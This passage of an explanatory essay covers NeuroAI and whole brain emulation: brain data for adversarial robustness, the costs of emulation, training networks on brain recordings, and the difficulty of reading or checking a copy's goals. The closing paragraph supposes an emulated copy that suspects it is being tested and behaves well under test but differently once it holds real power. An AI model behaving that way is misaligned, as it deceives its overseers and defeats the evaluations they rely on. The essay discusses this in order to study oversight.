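The history supports a weaker version of this claim. The networks that succeeded in 2012 followed the broad plan of the visual system, but they learned the rest from labelled photographs, not neural recordings. DiCarlo also wrote that no artificial system could use language to communicate or write poetry. Language models now do both, mainly because their developers used more text and computing power. Brain measurements were not essential for that, though they may still help with particular weaknesses.

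One such weakness is adversarial images, pictures with small changes that people barely notice but that make a network misidentify them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes an experiment that gave networks a new first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The design drew on recordings from 102 neurons in macaque monkeys. Accuracy under strong attacks of this kind rose by 37.1%, 36.4% and 18.1% for three standard networks. The researchers needed to know how those neurons respond to patterns of light, but they didn't need to know what a monkey knows.

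Engineers who copy a brain's wiring can't assume that the wiring is responsible for their machine's success. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked highly realistically. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for moving six legs. The trained network must have supplied those instructions, much as the language model in a brain decoder supplies fluent sentences.

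Engineers may also be able to leave out much of the brain's layout. One map divides the human cortex into 180 areas, but some infants recover fully from brain damage, and people have held jobs without a cerebellum. Byrnes suggests some of this organisation only speeds up learning. If engineers aren't sure whether an arrangement matters, they can copy it from the neuroscience literature without knowing what it is for, then remove it and see whether the machine gets worse.

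### Emulating a brain without understanding it

A machine that learns as the woman does would still have to learn the route to the bakery. Whole brain emulation is meant to copy her memories too. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed that this might not require understanding the brain as a whole. Engineers would need a detailed enough description of its parts at one moment, and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

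Suppose x(t) is the real state of her brain and body at time t, and x̂(t) is the state that the emulation predicts from a scan made at time T₀. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for success, as Mineault and colleagues report it, amounts to

‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ < ε for all t > T₀

where ε is the largest error allowed. No real copy could meet this for long if ε were small, because chance events at synapses would soon make even two identical brains behave a little differently. A fairer test would be whether the copy does things that she might have done.

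The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, argues that such a copy should be possible because brains evolved to process signals. He expects the physical features that carry signals to be largely separate from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals and ignore the rest. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so he thinks people will learn to emulate their signalling within a thousand years at most. An emulated brain would then consist of a very large number of emulated cells.

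Byrnes answers with cases where the relevant signals were hard to find. When a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes her milk flow. The cells fire together, although no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches on which neurons usually receive signals.

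An engineer who wanted only the milk could program a pulse every few minutes and ignore the dendrites. Someone emulating the brain cell by cell would have to include the dendrites' chemistry, perhaps without knowing that it mattered. Many other cells have receptors that set off long chains of reactions, which can change almost anything about the cell, including its rules for learning.

The philosophy paper *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* helps explain why no single list covers the details that matter. An artificial heart is a good duplicate of a heart if it pumps blood, even though it differs from a real one in most other ways. Likewise, a duplicate of a brain needs only the causal powers relevant to what someone wants to reproduce, and scientists have to identify those powers by experiment. For the woman's route, the details that matter might include the sizes of her synapses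 or, if Gallistel is right, molecules inside her neurons.

#### How would anyone find the errors?

Suppose the engineers run the emulation and it can't find the bakery. The fault might lie in the scan, in the model of one type of synapse or in a chemical that nobody included. If they understood how the hippocampus stores routes, they could check whether the emulated hippocampus was storing them that way. Without that understanding, Byrnes argues, they would have a model that didn't work and little idea how to fix it. Even if the emulation did find the bakery, they wouldn't know what else was wrong with it.

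Defenders of emulation can argue that engineers could compare the copy with recordings from the original, one neuron at a time, without knowing what any neuron is for. This works best in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on structure, activity and chemistry from individual worms, fish and flies, then using it to learn which details an emulation needs. They warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's settings, so researchers would also have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects.

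Nobody can do this for a whole human brain, and recording every one of its neurons individually may never be possible. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest for humans, the case that interests most supporters of emulation. But emulation without understanding might still work there, because lessons from small animals might carry over. Byrnes concedes in a comment on the same article that the failure to emulate the worm isn't decisive evidence about humans.

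A simple copy of a fly's brain can get some things right. When researchers activated neurons that sense sugar or water in Shiu's model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are necessary for the fly to start feeding, Futurism reports. The model's creators could check this because biologists already knew a good deal about how flies feed.

Emulations of larger brains are mostly still plans. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon Systems intended to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder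 to trace than those of a larval zebrafish. Running even a simple model of the mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor held in 2025.

Byrnes prefers an emulation that its builders understand. They would work out the brain's learning procedures and write them as readable code, with names such as "prediction error" for the quantities. Then they would fill in the learned connection strengths from a scan of one person. Both he and his opponents would begin with a human connectome, so they can agree on that step even though they disagree about what should follow.

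A reader's comment under his article proposes training a network to reproduce an animal's behaviour in a detailed virtual world, without copying the animal's neurons. That might capture how a mouse usually acts, but as with the language model trained on a diary, the network's output would be a guess for anything its training data left out.

### Training artificial systems on brain activity

The remaining option is to use brain activity as a teacher. Researchers usually train a network on an ordinary task, such as naming objects, and also reward it for treating two pictures as similar when the brain does. In simplified form, they minimise

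task error + α Σ (Bᵢⱼ − Nᵢⱼ)²

where Bᵢⱼ is how similar the brain's responses to pictures i and j are, Nᵢⱼ is the same for the network, and α sets how much the match counts. Nobody has to know what any neuron represents, because the method uses only the relations between responses.

The table gives results collected in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. The experiments on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, matched similarities in roughly this way. The experiment with 458 neurons instead trained the network to predict those neurons' responses.

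| Brain data | Test for the artificial network | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex | Small grey pictures with random noise | 12.9% and 22.5%, in two tests |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex | Adversarial versions of familiar kinds of picture | 13.3% and 20.9%, for two types of attack |
| The same 188 neurons | Adversarial versions of unfamiliar kinds of picture | 9.6% and 11.1%, for two types of attack |
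| 458 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | Corrupted photographs | 9.0% |

These are large gains from a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, but most of the experiments compared the new network with one that had no special protection. Engineers already have a better defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures labelled with the correct answers. Experiments would be more useful if they tested whether brain data can beat adversarial training or add to it.

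Mineault and colleagues tested whether matching a brain's internal representations could make a network more robust, using an artificial network in place of the brain. They made a robust "teacher" through adversarial training, then trained "students" to classify simple one-dimensional patterns. With the smallest training set, students that learned only from the teacher's answers classified 45% of adversarial examples correctly. Students that also matched how similarly the teacher represented different patterns got 62%, and students that had adversarial training themselves got 68%. Adding similarity matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

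Imitating a robust system's internal activity therefore helped, even though the students never saw what made the teacher robust, but the simpler defence helped more. In a further test with photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the team added noise to the teacher's activity. Recordings from real brains are always noisy, so the roadmap suggests first training a network to predict neurons' responses, which might remove some of the noise.

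There is less evidence for language. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a 2024 experiment by Moussa and colleagues, who further trained three families of speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. Afterwards, the models more closely matched brain areas that process meaning, relied less on the raw sound of speech and did better at tasks such as recognising words. Another group trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that this group may have had too little data, and recommends recording a few people for tens or even hundreds of hours each.

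Engineers also have to weigh brain data against what they can learn by simply asking people. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, whereas the systems in the roadmap's survey that decode speech from implanted electrodes averaged between about 9 and 13. Researchers have also improved vision models by asking people which pictures look alike or which parts of a picture matter. Brain recordings would be most valuable for things people can't or won't report, such as how they avoid a car accident or whether they are lying.

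When researchers can't read the content of brain recordings, it is hard for them to control what a network learns from them. If a team trained a model on the brain activity of a judge known for fairness, the recordings would also reflect whether she was tired, whom she found attractive and any prejudice that she usually overrules. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only the beneficial features of human minds, because people also wage wars and favour their own groups. To do that, researchers must know which part of the activity produces the fairness, which requires an explanation of the activity as well as the recordings.

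### Why a copy is as hard to read as the original

A machine that copied the woman's learning procedure would build its own memories, and even designers who understood the procedure would have no labels for those memories. An emulation of her brain would contain her existing connections, also without labels. Even in Byrnes's preferred version, which has readable code, her beliefs and desires would be in what he calls "giant illegible databases of numbers".

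It is difficult to give a machine a goal when nobody can read its concepts. Suppose programmers want a machine to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. They could write code that rewards thoughts about a cure if they knew which pattern of activity represented a cure. But the machine develops that concept as it learns, somewhere in a structure that nobody designed, and early in training it doesn't have the concept yet. Similarly, genes can't make people want descendants by strengthening the right neurons, because each brain develops the concept of descendants in its own way, if it develops it at all. Genes affect behaviour through cruder means, such as hunger and sexual desire.

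Checking a machine's goals is difficult for the same reason. Byrnes expects a machine that learned like a brain to hold millions of separate pieces of knowledge, some as hard to put into words as the habits of a charming salesman. At an hour per piece, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to examine a million of them. The machine would keep learning during the inspection unless its owners paused it, and a less careful company might not pause its own machine.

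Better tools could shorten the hour, and inspectors might need to read only the pieces that affect what the machine wants, but they would have to know where to find them. Copying the brain's division between drives and learned knowledge might help, because engineers could write the drives themselves and watch them operate. But drives also lead to learned wants, as the woman's innate hunger led her to want bread from that bakery, so engineers would still have to find out what the machine had learned to want.

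An emulation of a known person offers another kind of evidence, because people have long experience of judging one another. The woman's friends could tell whether the copy seemed like her. Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulations might be safer than other advanced AI, partly because they would have human values and people could understand them. Mineault and colleagues reply that human values include aggression and a desire for power, and they doubt that our intuitions about people would apply to a mind running much faster than ours. The woman's friends also have no experience of how she would behave if she could be copied a thousand times.

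Byrnes points out that opacity could be a protection. People could run an emulation that nobody understood, but they would probably break it if they tried to change it. If they understood it, someone could give it ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. He would therefore prefer the unreadable version, but he doubts that anyone can build it.

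### Probing, pausing and rerunning a copy

The best reply to these worries is that a digital copy would be much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could measure every part of the copy, save its state and return to that state as often as they liked. They could ask the emulated woman for directions, restore her to the moment before the question, change one group of neurons and ask again. If they also reused the same random numbers, any difference in her answer would come from the change they made.

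They could also adapt the Jacobian lens, the method for finding words in a language model's activity, to the emulation, though using it on a living person would be impractical. Some brain simulation software can now calculate the effects of many small changes at once, as software for artificial networks does. Spikes complicate the mathematics because they are all-or-nothing, but approximate methods exist. If the lens worked, researchers might find "church" in the emulation's activity before it said the word, then replace it with "bank" and see whether the emulation took a different turning.

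So copying a brain might make it easier to read, which is a strong reason to try it with worms and flies. But we can learn about the original from experiments on a copy only if the copy works the same way, as *The digital sphinx* shows. Emulating a person also raises a moral problem. If the copy could suffer, restoring her to the same moment a thousand times might be cruel, and saving her state would not amount to consent.

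Researchers could also use repeated runs to check a copy's goals. They could give a thousand copies a chance to lie or steal and compare what they did. Restoring a saved state would stop the copies from remembering earlier tests, but they might still suspect that they were being tested. A copy might behave well in a test and differently once it had real power, just as a person may behave differently in a job interview and in office. Researchers could put a copy in charge of a simulated power station and start again if it caused a blackout, but they couldn't start again if it caused one at a real power station.
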